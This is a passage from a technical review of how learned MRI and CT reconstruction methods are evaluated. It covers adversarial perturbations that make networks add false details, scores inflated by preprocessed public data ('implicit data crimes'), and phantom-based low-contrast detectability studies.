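For one comparison they moved from fastMRI knees to 18 knee volumes from Stanford. The Stanford slices are 0.6 mm thick instead of 3 mm, which makes the scans noisier, and the scanner recorded each volume as a single three-dimensional measurement instead of slice by slice. SSIM fell by a similar amount for every method, so the better methods stayed ahead. However, the Stanford k-space grid is smaller, at 320 × 320 against an average of 640 × 360, and VarNet was particularly sensitive to this, so the team enlarged the Stanford data for VarNet before the comparison. This is a reasonable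 way to separate the effect of grid size from the other differences, but a hospital that used VarNet without noticing the mismatch would get a worse result.

They then trained or tuned all the methods on knees and tested them on 100 brain images, and did the reverse with 100 knee images. The average scores again fell by similar amounts, but the errors differed. On some brain images, both networks trained on knees left aliasing that they had not learned to remove. Compressed sensing left aliasing whether or not the anatomy had changed, and ConvDecoder was more stable. On the knee images, the networks trained on brains produced vertical artefacts in the lower part of the image.

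To find difficult scans, Darestani and colleagues selected the 100 of 995 knee slices with the lowest SSIM after reconstruction by i-RIM, a network that was not part of the comparison. All four methods they compared did worse on these slices, by about the same amount. The difficult slices had less of their energy in the centre of k-space, which the masks always keep, and more in the outer parts, which the masks mostly skip. In a few cases the reference image was noisy, so even a good reconstruction would have scored badly.

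To test small features, the team placed a 3 × 3 pixel square, as bright as the brightest pixel, at every position in an image and measured the error inside the square after reconstruction. The error depended on the position. For example, VarNet and compressed sensing did worse in dark regions. Compressed sensing has no comparable training, so VarNet's training set alone does not explain this weakness. The square is much more conspicuous than most lesions, so the test is better at showing where a method is weak than how small a lesion it can recover.

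Darestani and colleagues also used 22 fastMRI knee images in which annotators had marked real abnormalities, and measured the error only in the marked regions. VarNet had the lowest error, followed by the U-Net, ConvDecoder and compressed sensing, the same order as for overall image quality. This is evidence against the idea that networks gain their high scores by sacrificing small details. But the sample is small, and mean squared error over a region does not measure whether a radiologist could still recognise a tear. Even the best method may miss a lesion. The paper points to a knee in the 2019 fastMRI competition in which every competing network failed to recover a meniscal tear that might have needed surgery.

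They considered a more aggressive test by Cheng and colleagues, which generates many small random features and keeps the one a given network reconstructs worst. They decided against using it to compare methods because, like the perturbation search, it may not find the worst feature for every method.

### Making a network draw a false line

The searches above look for any large change in the output. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, tried to make networks add one particular false detail. They took a network's normal reconstruction F(z) of the k-space data z and drew a short white line at its centre to make a target image t. They then searched for a perturbation δ that minimised

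‖m ⊙ (F(z + δ) − t)‖² / ‖m‖₁ + ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (F(z + δ) − F(z))‖² / ‖1 − m‖₁

The mask m is 1 in the region of the line and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term is the mean squared difference from the target inside the region, and the second is the mean squared change everywhere else. A perfect attack would add the line and leave the rest of the image unchanged. The optimization started from random noise, ran for 150 steps, and changed only the real part of each k-space value, by at most 10⁻⁶. The attack does not need a complete reference scan.

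The team attacked pretrained U-Nets and VarNets on fastMRI data. The table compares each scan with and without the perturbation, first as a zero-filled image (the input) and then as the network's reconstruction (the output). The values are averages over each data set.

| Network and data | Input PSNR (dB) | Output PSNR (dB) | Output NRMSE | Output SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single-coil knees | 55.6 | 34.2 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
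| U-Net, multi-coil knees | 50.4 | 28.5 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| U-Net, multi-coil brains | 61.7 | 26.0 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| VarNet, multi-coil knees | 50.7 | 31.7 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| VarNet, multi-coil brains | 60.1 | 41.7 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

The inputs were almost identical, with an NRMSE of 0.01 to 0.02 and an SSIM that rounds to 1.00, so the perturbations were probably several times smaller than the largest ones that Darestani and colleagues used. The outputs differed much more, and the added line accounts for only part of the difference. A white line of 40 × 2 pixels across tissue at 30% of the maximum brightness would by itself limit the PSNR of a 320 × 320 image to about 34 dB. The U-Net's averages of 26 and 28.5 dB on multi-coil data imply further damage, and Buğday and colleagues describe distortions well outside the target region. In knees the shape of the joint often changed, and in brains some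 distortions resembled folds that did not exist. These descriptions are the team's own assessment of example images, which no radiologists judged. The team also acknowledges that the added detail may not always be very visible.

They do not report how often the line appeared. They infer that the attack succeeded because the final value of the objective was almost always around 10⁻⁸ or less. But a mean squared error of 10⁻⁸ is a root-mean-square error of 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times the limit on the perturbation and may be large compared with the image, because raw fastMRI values are very small. An input PSNR of 50 dB means that the brightest pixel is about 300 times the typical change in the input image. If this change is about 10⁻⁶, the brightest pixel is about 3 × 10⁻⁴, and an error of 10⁻⁴ would be a third of that. So a tiny value of the objective does not prove that the line appeared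 as intended, and the changes in the output scores are better evidence that the networks are unstable.

Buğday and colleagues also tried to detect the false details without a complete scan. They reconstructed each set of measurements with total variation and scored the network's output against that image. An invented detail should have reduced the agreement between the two, but the scores for perturbed and unperturbed scans overlapped almost completely. A total-variation image already differs from a network's output in texture everywhere, so a short line adds little to the difference. The approach also assumes that the perturbation doesn't affect the classical method, which is plausible here because the attack targeted the network, and Darestani and colleagues found that such perturbations degraded compressed-sensing reconstructions only mildly.

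The team notes that most earlier work seems to support the view that classical methods are stable and neural networks are not, but that there is no consensus yet. They did not attack a classical method, so their results cannot settle the question.

### Whether worst cases matter in a hospital

Darestani and colleagues describe an MRI scanner as a closed system without an explicit adversary, and nobody in a hospital is likely to search for the perturbation that most damages a patient's scan. They still consider worst cases worth studying because faulty coils, drift of the main magnetic field, poor field correction and patient movement all change the measurements.

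Antun and colleagues argue that harmful perturbations "are not necessarily rare events". They took the smallest harmful perturbation for Deep MRI, added random noise about a quarter as large, and saw substantially the same artefact. This suggests that harmful perturbations fill a region around the one the search found and so have a nonzero probability, although the researchers acknowledge that this probability may be very difficult to estimate.

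The experiment shows that extra noise does not cancel a harmful perturbation, which is a much weaker result than showing that noise can create one. A random vector with 25,600 independent components has, on average, about 1/160 of its length along any one direction, because √25,600 = 160. Noise a quarter as large as the harmful perturbation would therefore typically change the component in the harmful direction by less than 0.2%, so it is unsurprising that the artefact survived. To match the perturbation in that direction, random noise would typically have to be about 160 times as large as the perturbation. If the perturbation were 1% of the size of the data, the noise would be about 1.6 times as large as the data.

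This calculation assumes a single harmful direction. If a network has thousands, ordinary noise is much more likely to cause failures, and none of these experiments measured how many there are. Buğday and colleagues conclude that hallucinations can easily arise from noise alone, but they did not test this. They could have done so by comparing the outputs at the first and last steps of their search, which begins with random noise under the same limit of 10⁻⁶.

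Faults and patient movement are a more serious concern than random noise because they are not spread evenly over all directions. Antun and colleagues make this point by describing a real perturbation as the sum of generic noise and a very specific disturbance from movement, anatomy or equipment. A moving head changes many k-space lines in a coordinated way, and the change can be far larger than the noise. Finding out whether such changes resemble the harmful perturbations requires tests with real or simulated faults, not an unrestricted search over perturbations.

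A network can also invent structures from unperturbed data. In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration present a CT image that a neural network enlarged from a version with a quarter of the resolution. The network added two loops of bowel and features that looked like plaque. The errors were evident only in comparison with the image from the complete data. The paper contrasts these errors with the streaks that appear when a scanner measures from too few angles, which a reader can easily recognise and trace to their cause.

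Adding noise during training makes networks more stable but somewhat reduces their performance, as Granstedt and colleagues also report. AUTOMAP's training data contained white noise, yet a perturbation that looked like noise still made the heart symbol disappear from its reconstruction. Buğday and colleagues suggest training on perturbations from their own attack, although adversarial training can also reduce accuracy.

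## Experiments on preprocessed public data ("implicit data crimes")

Ordinary data handling can make a method look better than it is. According to *'Off Label' Use of Imaging Databases Could Lead to Bias* (2022), a news release from the Cockrell School of Engineering at the University of Texas at Austin, researchers at the university and at Berkeley could not replicate the promising results of a published imaging study. After several months, they realised that the study had used already processed images instead of raw data.

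Efrat Shimron, Jonathan Tamir, Ke Wang and Michael Lustig then measured how much such processing improves a method's scores. They called the publication of these inflated results "implicit data crimes", after the older term "inverse crime", which means testing a method on data simulated with the same model the method uses.

### Three methods on deliberately processed scans

Shimron and colleagues made several versions of the same raw fastMRI scans by preprocessing them in controlled steps. Most of their results come from knee scans, with 1,427 slices from 80 people for training and 122 slices from seven other people for testing. To see how injuries appear in the reconstructions, they also trained on 2,849 fat-suppressed knee slices from 300 people and looked at images with visible abnormalities. They left out the slices at the edge of each knee, which contain mostly noise.

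They compared three methods:

- Compressed sensing with wavelets has one setting, the weight λ of the sparsity penalty.
- Dictionary learning describes each small patch of the image as a sum of a few patterns. It learns the patterns from the undersampled scan itself, so it needs no other patients' images.
- MoDL is an unrolled network of six rounds, with a U-Net in each.

The team tuned and trained every method separately on each version of the data, as a researcher would when optimising a method for a downloaded database. This also means that badly chosen settings cannot explain the differences between versions. Tuning dictionary learning alone took 77,686 runs over more than four weeks on 200 processors. Every image received a new random mask, so the network could not adapt to a particular mask.

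### Padded k-space

The first kind of processing takes place inside the scanner. It affects a later experiment in five steps:

1. The scanner measures a block of k-space, for example 320 × 320 positions for each coil.
2. Its software surrounds the block with zeros to make a grid of 640 × 640. The inverse Fourier transform of this grid is an image with four times as many pixels but no additional detail.
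3. The software combines the coils by squaring their values at each pixel, adding the squares and taking the root. The result is an image without negative values or phase, and this image goes into the database.
4. A researcher downloads the image, applies a forward Fourier transform and obtains a full 640 × 640 grid that looks like a complete scan. The measured data occupy the central quarter. Around them are artificial values, which come from step 3. The magnitude of a smooth wave has sharp corners where the wave crosses zero, and corners contain higher frequencies than the wave itself.
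5. The researcher applies a mask to the whole grid to simulate a fast scan.

Compressed-sensing masks usually sample the centre of k-space more densely than the edges. In an unpadded scan, the dense region covers only the coarsest patterns, but padding moves all the true data towards the centre, so the dense region covers a larger share of them. Shimron and colleagues use "effective sampling rate" to mean the share of the true data that the mask keeps.

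They tested this with masks that keep 17% of the whole grid, or about R = 6, and averaged over 15 random masks for each setting. With 2× padding, the effective rate was 24% for a mask that favours the centre weakly and 38% for one that favours it strongly. If padding doubles each side of the grid, the true data fill a quarter of it, and the other numbers follow:

| Mask | Samples in the 640 × 640 grid | Samples in the true 320 × 320 block | Effective rate | Effective R |
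|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same density everywhere | 69,632 | 17,408 | 17% | about 6 |
| Weakly favours the centre | 69,632 | 24,576 | 24% | 4.1 |
| Strongly favours the centre | 69,632 | 38,912 | 38% | 2.6 |

The strong mask keeps 38% of the central quarter and about 10% of everything else, or 17% overall (0.25 × 38% + 0.75 × 10%). The researcher would report R = 6, although the method received more than twice as much true data as a real scan at R = 6 would supply. If every sample fell in the central block, the effective rate would be 4 × 17% = 68%. In the most extreme settings the team tried, the effective rate exceeded 55%.

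The artificial part of the grid is also easy to reconstruct. It contained only zeros before the coils were combined and holds little energy afterwards, so a method that leaves the gaps close to zero makes only small errors there.

Padding improved the scores of all three methods. The table shows the averages for the 122 test slices at R = 4, with and without the 2× padding that many scanners apply by default.

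| Method and mask | NRMSE, no padding | NRMSE, 2× padding | Change | SSIM, no padding | SSIM, 2× padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing, weak | 0.0131 | 0.0098 | −26% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Compressed sensing, strong | 0.0119 | 0.0079 | −34% | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Dictionary learning, weak | 0.0167 | 0.0106 | −37% | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Dictionary learning, strong | 0.0138 | 0.0080 | −42% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
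| MoDL, weak | 0.0131 | 0.0081 | −38% | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| MoDL, strong | 0.0114 | 0.0068 | −41% | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The error fell by 26% to 42%, and for every method it fell more with the strong mask than with the weak one. The team tested five amounts of padding, and the scores improved steadily from one to the next. All three methods also produced sharper images of an injured knee from the padded version, and the injury was easier to see. The padding made the reconstruction problem easier, so the images are good and a researcher who looked at them would find nothing wrong.

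### JPEG compression

The second kind of processing is JPEG compression, which happens when a hospital or database stores the image. JPEG divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 cosine patterns, and rounds the weights of these patterns, which turns many small weights into zeros. A quality factor, usually 75 by default, controls how coarse the rounding is, and lower values remove more detail.

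Shimron and colleagues trained and tested the methods on uncompressed images and on images with quality factors of 75, 50 and 20. As the compression became stronger, the images looked worse and the error fell. The reason is that the reference image is compressed as well. If x is the original image, J(x) its compressed version and x̂ the reconstruction, the experiment measures ‖x̂ − J(x)‖, whereas a doctor would care about ‖x̂ − x‖. By the triangle inequality,

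‖x̂ − x‖ ≥ ‖J(x) − x‖ − ‖x̂ − J(x)‖

Suppose the compression changes the image by 2% and the measured error is 0.5%. The real error is then at least 1.5%, three times the measured error. A method that reproduced J(x) perfectly would have zero measured error but still lack every detail that the compression removed. Any test that takes its reference from cleaned data can understate error in the same way, including tests of interpretability methods on cleaned activations.

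Compression also makes the reconstruction problem easier. The compressed image is sparser, which suits compressed sensing, and the other two methods can learn its simpler structure from the data.

| Method | R | NRMSE, uncompressed | NRMSE, quality factor 20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing | 2 | 0.0091 | 0.0030 | −67% |
| Compressed sensing | 3 | 0.0127 | 0.0065 | −48% |
| Compressed sensing | 4 | 0.0149 | 0.0091 | −39% |
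| Dictionary learning | 2 | 0.0114 | 0.0073 | −36% |
| Dictionary learning | 3 | 0.0155 | 0.0117 | −25% |
| Dictionary learning | 4 | 0.0195 | 0.0166 | −15% |
| MoDL | 2 | 0.0064 | 0.0036 | −44% |
| MoDL | 3 | 0.0095 | 0.0058 | −39% |
| MoDL | 4 | 0.0111 | 0.0071 | −36% |

The study's abstract gives the artificial improvement as "up to 48%", but the largest value in the study's table is 67%. *Subtle Data Crimes* (Shimron, Tamir, Wang and Lustig, 2021), the preprint of the study, includes the same table and gives the improvement as 25% to 48% "in some cases". These are the lowest and highest values for R = 3, so the abstract probably refers to that setting. The news release from Texas describes images that were up to 48% better and "visibly clearer and sharper", which combines results from two experiments. The padded images were sharper, but their error fell by at most 42%. The 48% comes from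 the experiment on compressed images, which looked worse.

A quality factor of 20 compresses images much more heavily than the default of 75, at which the effect is smaller but harder to notice. In one knee slice, MoDL's images from uncompressed and default-compressed data looked alike, but the error was 30% lower with the compressed data. In an earlier conference abstract, Shimron, Tamir and colleagues measured how default compression affected compressed sensing and dictionary learning on brain images, and found that it lowered the error by about 10%. They also described that amount of compression as visually unnoticeable.

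### Networks trained on processed data and tested on unprocessed data

An inflated score matters most if someone then uses the method on real scans. Shimron and colleagues imitated this by testing each trained network on processed and unprocessed versions of the same test set. The networks did worse on the unprocessed version, and the gap grew with the amount of processing used in training. The performance of the network trained on 2× padded data fell by 47% on unpadded data. In three knee images, the area around the meniscus (the cartilage pad in the joint) was more blurred, and some fine details were barely visible.

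The team interprets this as poor generalisation, meaning that what a network learns from processed data does not carry over to unprocessed data. The 47% figure does not prove that, because it compares one network's results on an easy and a hard version of the same images. Testing whether the training did any harm requires a comparison with a network trained on unpadded data, and the earlier table allows a rough one. A MoDL network trained and tested on unpadded data had an error 62% to 68% higher than one trained and tested on padded data.

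Assuming the 47% refers to NRMSE, it could be an increase over the padded score. The network trained on padded data would then have an error of about 0.0100 with the strong mask, better than the 0.0114 of the network trained on unpadded data. If instead the padded score was 47% below the unpadded one, the network's error would be about 0.0128, or 13% worse. With the weak mask, it would be either slightly better or 17% worse. Training on padded data may therefore have raised the error by about a sixth or not at all, and most of the 47% comes from losing the artificial advantage of testing on padded data. A hospital would still get worse quality than the published results led it to expect.

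The experiment has other limits. The test slices come from only seven people, and slices of one knee resemble each other, so 122 is a generous count of independent cases. The team used one network design, one source of data and no radiologists. (They also give the size of each padded data set as 2,971 images in one place, which does not match the 1,427 training and 122 test slices they list elsewhere.)

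All the images, including the "unprocessed" ones, were single-coil magnitude images. This gives every method a further advantage, because the k-space of an image without phase is symmetric, so each value determines the one on the opposite side of the centre. For example, a random mask that keeps each position independently with 25% probability determines 1 − 0.75² = 44% of the positions for a method that knows the image has no phase. The baseline was therefore already easier than a real scan, and the study does not show how the three methods would compare with one another, or with their processed scores, on multi-coil data with phase.

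### Whether processed data rank methods fairly

Researchers often defend using processed data by saying they only want to know which method is better. If processing helps every method equally, the ranking should stay the same. Shimron and colleagues accept that such comparisons are sometimes useful, but object that readers also compare numbers between papers, especially the acceleration factor (R). In their example, one group claims good images at R = 10 when the effective factor is only 2. A careful group that uses raw data cannot match that claim and has a harder time publishing.

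Their tables also contain evidence against the defence. At R = 2 on uncompressed images, MoDL had a lower error than compressed sensing (0.0064 against 0.0091), but on JPEG images with a quality factor of 20, compressed sensing was ahead (0.0030 against 0.0036). This is probably because JPEG rounding produces the kind of sparse image that compressed sensing assumes, so compressed sensing gained more than the other methods. Padding also changed the ranking with the weak mask. Without padding, compressed sensing and MoDL had the same NRMSE and compressed sensing had the higher SSIM (0.91 against 0.89). With padding, MoDL was ahead on both. Shimron and colleagues do not discuss these reversals and describe the three methods as similarly affected. The test set had only seven people, so the smaller differences might also be due to chance.

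*Validation and Generalizability of Self-Supervised Image Reconstruction Methods for Undersampled MRI* (2022) compares truly accelerated scans with complete scans from which the researchers deleted data afterwards. Images from the truly accelerated scans had noticeable spatial distortions and local changes in contrast, but the methods ranked in the same order on both kinds of data. This is the best evidence for the defence, although it concerns deleted data, not padding or compression.

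*Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (2026) compared total variation with a plug-and-play method on 200 images of digits scanned from 20 angles. The plug-and-play method is iterative and uses a learned denoiser instead of a hand-written regulariser. The study first ran the comparison as an inverse crime and then generated the data on finer grids, retuning every method each time. At noise levels of 0.05 and above, the conclusions were the same however the data were generated. At 0.01, the ranking of the methods could change with the data model and with the algorithm used to solve the total-variation problem. Without noise, the gap between the plug-and-play method and one version of total variation changed by up to 5.5 dB. The paper suggests, without testing it, that total variation fits the data almost exactly when it assumes no noise, which makes it sensitive to any error in the model.

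These results suggest that a ranking of methods based on processed data is safer when the differences between them are large and the processing does not favour one method's assumptions. Researchers can check whether it does only if they know how the data were processed.

### How common the practice is

Nobody seems to have published a count of the studies affected. Shimron and colleagues noticed the practice while reviewing papers and consider it increasingly common. They found signs of zero padding in images from two public collections, the IXI brain data set from Imperial College London and the Human Connectome Project. For compression, they point out that 73.3% of websites contain JPEG images, which is weak evidence about medical databases.

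Many researchers still use such images, and some label the data clearly. *MS-Glance* (2024), which proposes a training objective for image reconstruction, includes tests on proton-density images from IXI and on fastMRI knees. It calls the first a simulation data set and the second a raw one, so readers can see which scores come from real measurements.

The size of the bias in such studies also depends on the mask. The fastMRI mask for R = 4, for example, keeps the central 8% of the lines and another 17% spread over the rest. If padding had doubled the number of lines, the true data would occupy the central half, which would contain the 8% and a little less than half of the 17%, or about 15.8% of all lines. The mask would therefore sample about 32% of the true lines (15.8/50), giving an effective R of about 3.2 instead of 4. This error is much smaller than the one from the strongly centred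 masks, but it would still affect a comparison with results on raw data.

### Complete scans with calculated lines

Even a data set with real k-space may not contain a complete measurement. Clinical scanners routinely skip lines and use parallel imaging to calculate the missing ones. If a database stores the filled-in k-space, the data look like a complete scan. In *Parallel Imaging Reconstruction in Public Datasets Biases Downstream Analysis* (2024), Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir tested what happens when researchers use such data as the reference. One public example they give is the knee data set SKM-TEA, whose makers disclosed that they had filled in the k-space after a scan at R = 2.

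They began with complete scans and simulated both stages. First they kept every second or fourth line of k-space, reconstructed the image with SENSE, a standard parallel-imaging method, and calculated a "complete" k-space from it. Then they undersampled this k-space by factors from 1 to 8, reconstructed again with SENSE, and measured the difference between the two images. They tested a simulated phantom with different amounts of noise, one 32-coil brain scan, and brain slices from 300 people in fastMRI. The error was lower than with truly complete data, and it dropped to zero when the second stage kept the same lines as the first.

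For example, a scanner might measure lines 1, 3, 5 and 7 and calculate lines 2, 4, 6 and 8 as weighted sums of them. A researcher who later keeps only the odd lines and applies the same weights will recover the even lines exactly. The reconstruction will then match the reference perfectly, even if the calculated lines differ from what the scanner would have measured.

Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir (2025), in *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes*, turned this into a formula. They treat parallel imaging as interpolation, where W(S, T) is the table of weights that predicts the k-space values at positions T from those at positions S. The error that an experiment reports is then ΔWᵀy, where y holds the values the scanner measured and

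ΔW = W(measured, kept) · W(kept, all) − W(measured, all)

The first term goes from the measured positions to those the researcher kept, then to the full grid, while the second goes directly to the full grid. The experiment measures only the difference between these routes, so errors they share do not appear in the score. When the kept positions are the same as the measured ones, the difference is zero apart from small effects of regularisation.

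They also derive an upper limit on the reported error at each point of k-space, which separates into the size of the signal and a factor that depends only on the sampling positions and the coils. Researchers could therefore calculate this factor without patient data. On a simulated phantom of 32 × 32 pixels with four coils, the limit correctly predicted where in k-space the errors would appear. For a phantom sampled at R = 2 and then at R = 3, the calculated lines lowered the predicted error only slightly. The calculation can take time proportional to N⁶ for an N × N image, so going from 32 to 320 pixels multiplies the time by a million. Both studies tested only linear methods, not neural networks. A network trained on calculated lines might learn the scanner's interpolation rule instead of the anatomy, but this remains untested.

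### Deleted lines and hidden noise

Even with complete raw data, a test that deletes lines from a slow scan can still differ from a real fast scan. *Death by Retrospective Undersampling* (Rajput, Weinmueller and colleagues, 2024) simulates the MRI physics to show how large the difference can be. Each radio pulse changes the magnetisation that the next pulse acts on. In some types of scan, the magnetisation settles into a steady state and the number of pulses makes no difference. In others, such as scans that first invert the magnetisation and record while it recovers, a shorter scan has fewer pulses, so each line has a different signal strength than it would in a slow scan. Deleting lines from the slow scan leaves the remaining lines at their original strengths.

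The researchers trained an unrolled network on simulated brains from which they had deleted four fifths of the data, and tested it on two other simulated brains of 70 slices each. The average error was 0.0035 when they deleted the test data in the same way and 0.0144 when they simulated an actual scan five times faster. SSIM fell from 0.99 to 0.94, and the images had visible artefacts. Training on correctly simulated fast scans solved the problem. The results come from one type of scan, with settings the researchers chose and no patients, so they show that the effect can be large but not how often it is large.

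Reference images can also contain noise. *Well-Designed k-Space Coverage is Important for Good MRI Denoising* (2025) uses 2,984 raw fastMRI brain slices from 373 people as its "noise-free" images, but warns that they do contain some noise and that such hidden noise has caused misinterpretation before.

### Remedies

Shimron and colleagues address their first recommendation to the people who publish data, who should describe every processing step. Researchers who have no raw data and must use processed images should:

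- Look at the k-space for signs of padding, which appear as a bright block surrounded by much weaker values, and crop the grid to that block.
- Report how the data were prepared.
- Estimate the bias by simulating the processing, and estimate how much performance would fall on unprocessed data.

Cropping restores the true sampling rate, but it can't recover the phase, the separate coil data or the detail lost to compression. In their earlier abstract, Shimron and colleagues suggested avoiding processed magnitude images altogether when simulating fast scans. They published their code and trained networks in mikgroup's *data_crimes*, so others can repeat the experiments on fastMRI data. The later studies described above extend the idea to new kinds of processing but do not repeat the original experiment.

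In a review, Heckel, Shimron and colleagues recommend training only on raw k-space and say that anyone who trains on synthetic data must test on raw data. The first recommendation is hard to follow because raw collections cover few body parts, diseases and scanner settings. *Synthesizing Complex-Valued Multicoil MRI Data from Magnitude-Only Images* (2023) therefore proposes generating the missing phase and coil information for ordinary clinical images, which are far more varied.

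Newer evidence suggests that how a network is tested matters more than where its training data came from. *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (2026) compared a network trained on simulated MRI physics with a VarNet trained on real scans. The test scans came from 25 people with Alzheimer's disease and 25 healthy people at a hospital in Shenzhen, and neither network had seen data from that hospital. Two radiologists judged the images without knowing which method had produced them. The simulation-trained network gave images without aliasing at effective acceleration factors of up to 5.1, and the VarNet did not. The researchers made the fast scans by deleting data from complete ones, so the test doesn't cover the changes in signal that Rajput and colleagues simulated.

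## Measurements on phantoms: CT

A CT phantom contains inserts of known size, position and density, so physicists can check a reconstruction against these rather than against a reference image, which may itself be noisy or processed. They can also scan a phantom repeatedly at many radiation doses, which would be unethical with a patient. Manufacturers and hospitals therefore use phantoms to estimate how far a new method could lower the dose. Learned methods mostly do well in these tests, but the result depends on the insert, the material around it and the dose.

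### Noise, resolution and detectability

A CT image gives each pixel a value in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1000. Noise is the standard deviation of these values in a region that should be uniform, such as a tank of water. The contrast-to-noise ratio compares an insert with its background:

CNR = |mean of insert − mean of background| / standard deviation of background

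The CNR doesn't account for the insert's size. Replacing each pixel with the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood cuts the noise to a third if the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. The CNR of a wide insert therefore triples, but a lesion one pixel in size keeps only a ninth of its contrast.

Su, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of a novel deep learning reconstruction algorithm on image quality*, relied mainly on the contrast-to-noise ratio (CNR). The network and the scanner come from Neusoft, whose CT business unit is among the authors' affiliations. The team filled 20 mm wide tubes with solutions of iodine, the contrast agent that makes blood vessels bright on CT, and scanned them at four X-ray tube voltages. These ranged from 120 kilovolts, with a radiation dose of 5.73 milligray (mGy), down to 60 kilovolts, with a dose of 0.33 mGy (94.2% less). They counted a solution as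 detectable if its CNR was at least 3.

At the lowest dose, the strongest network setting cut the noise from 23.7 to 3.6 HU and raised the CNR of the weakest solution from 3.1 to 19.6. Filtered back projection also passed the threshold at this dose but failed at the highest dose, with a CNR of 2.5, because iodine looks brighter at low voltage. Multiplying the CNR by the noise gives a contrast of about 74 HU at 60 kilovolts and 32 HU at 120. The 94.2% is therefore the difference between two scanner settings, and the network's share of it is unknown. The team made one scan per setting, did not test objects of different sizes, and did not analyse which doses gave equivalent images. They say the clinical implications need further validation.

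To measure resolution, physicists scan a rod with a sharp edge and calculate how much contrast remains in coarse and fine patterns. They also measure noise texture, because coarse blotches can look more like lesions than fine grain does. Strong iterative methods tend to make noise coarser, which is one reason manufacturers turned to neural networks.

Detectability is closer to a radiologist's work. In a two-alternative forced-choice test, a reader sees two images, one with a lesion and one without, and has to pick the one with the lesion. Guessing gives 50% correct answers. Software called a model observer can replace the reader by giving every image a score for how strongly it resembles one with a lesion. The detectability index d′ is the difference between the average scores with and without a lesion, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution,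 the expected share of correct answers is

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 1 gives 76%. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is also the probability that a reader is more suspicious of a random image with a lesion than of one without.

### Twenty readers and a liver phantom

Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *Low-contrast detectability and potential for radiation dose reduction*, tested GE's commercial network, TrueFidelity, at Oslo University Hospital. Their phantom imitates an upper abdomen and holds four liver inserts with faint lesions 4 to 8 mm wide. They scanned it three times at each of five doses and reconstructed every scan with filtered back projection, an iterative method at 50% strength, and the network at low, medium and high strength. Ten radiologists, eight medical physicists and two radiographers each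 judged 600 pairs of images.

The table shows how many percentage points the network added to the share of correct answers.

| Dose (mGy) | Medium strength vs filtered back projection | High strength vs filtered back projection | High strength vs iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +6.9 | +9.6 | +5.2 |
| 10 | +5.8 | +12.3 | +9.8 |
| 15 | +4.0 | +5.8 | +4.0 |
| 20 | +7.3 | +8.3 | +2.9 (not significant) |
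| 25 | +2.3 | +2.3 | +2.1 (not significant) |

(The paper's abstract gives the medium-strength gains at 5 and 10 mGy in reverse order.) At low strength, the network did about as well as the iterative method.

To estimate dose savings, the team fitted a curve to the share of correct answers for each method. The curve starts at 50% for zero dose and approaches 100% as the dose rises. They then found the dose at which the network's curve reached the same height as the curve for filtered back projection. The average saving was 39% at medium strength and 55% at high strength. Compared with the iterative method, the savings were 21% and 42%.

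These percentages are less direct than the gains in the table. For example, on the curve, the high-strength network at 4.4 mGy matches filtered back projection at 10 mGy, and the network at 2.1 mGy matches filtered back projection at 5 mGy. Both network doses are below the lowest dose the team scanned, so they depend on the assumed shape of the curve. At high doses, the readers found nearly all the larger lesions with every method, so the curves are almost flat there and a small error in their height becomes a large error in dose.

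GE reconstructed the network's images from the raw data because the hospital did not yet have the software. The hospital also has research agreements with GE and with the phantom's manufacturer. According to the paper, the authors had no individual conflicts of interest and had complete control of the data. The paper lists the single scanner, the single network and the lack of clinical validation as limitations. It also notes that choosing between two images leaves out the diagnostic reasoning a radiologist would apply to a liver lesion.

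### Thirteen readers and a realistic neck

Bellmann, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT*, tested whether such gains persist when the background looks like patient anatomy. They used a neck scan of a 22-year-old woman to make nine phantoms with radiopaque 3D printing. Eight had a lesion 1 cm wide and 30 HU darker than its surroundings, digitally inserted before printing at a different position in each, and the ninth had no lesion. They scanned the phantoms on a Canon scanner at six doses from 0.5 to 5.2 mGy and compared Canon's network (AiCE) with an iterative method and filtered back projection.

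Thirteen radiologists, seven of them still in training, viewed 936 images each. For each image, they decided whether it contained a lesion, stated their confidence and circled any lesion they found. A second, stricter analysis counted a detection only if the circle sufficiently overlapped the true lesion.

| Method | AUC for detection | AUC for detection in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| Canon's network | 0.724 | 0.407 |
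| Iterative | 0.696 | 0.338 |
| Filtered back projection | 0.671 | 0.313 |

The network was significantly better than both other methods on both measures, but dose made little difference. As dose increased from 0.5 to 5.2 mGy, the AUC for detection rose from 0.621 to 0.702 with filtered back projection and went from 0.725 to 0.720 with the network. Bellmann and colleagues explain that anatomy can hide a lesion more than noise does, so removing noise helps less than it would in a uniform phantom. They cite experiments by Solomon and colleagues in 2016 and Conzelmann and colleagues in 2022, in which complex backgrounds weakened the effect of dose compared with simple ones and changed the conclusions about dose and reconstruction.

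A flat dose curve does not prove that a tenfold dose reduction is safe. If anatomy limits the detection of a 1 cm lesion, the test can miss a loss of information that would matter for a 3 mm lesion. Bellmann and colleagues accept 0.5 mGy only if users also accept uncertainty about smaller features. They also list the use of one scanner and one anatomical background as limitations. Every image showed the same neck, so readers could become familiar with its normal structures, as they could not with a new patient.

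### Why a result in water may not hold in tissue

Filtered back projection is linear, so the image of a body with a lesion is the image of the body plus the image of the lesion. Apart from some effects of X-ray physics, a lesion therefore has the same contrast in water as in a liver. Neural networks are nonlinear, so a lesion's contrast in water may differ from its contrast in a liver.

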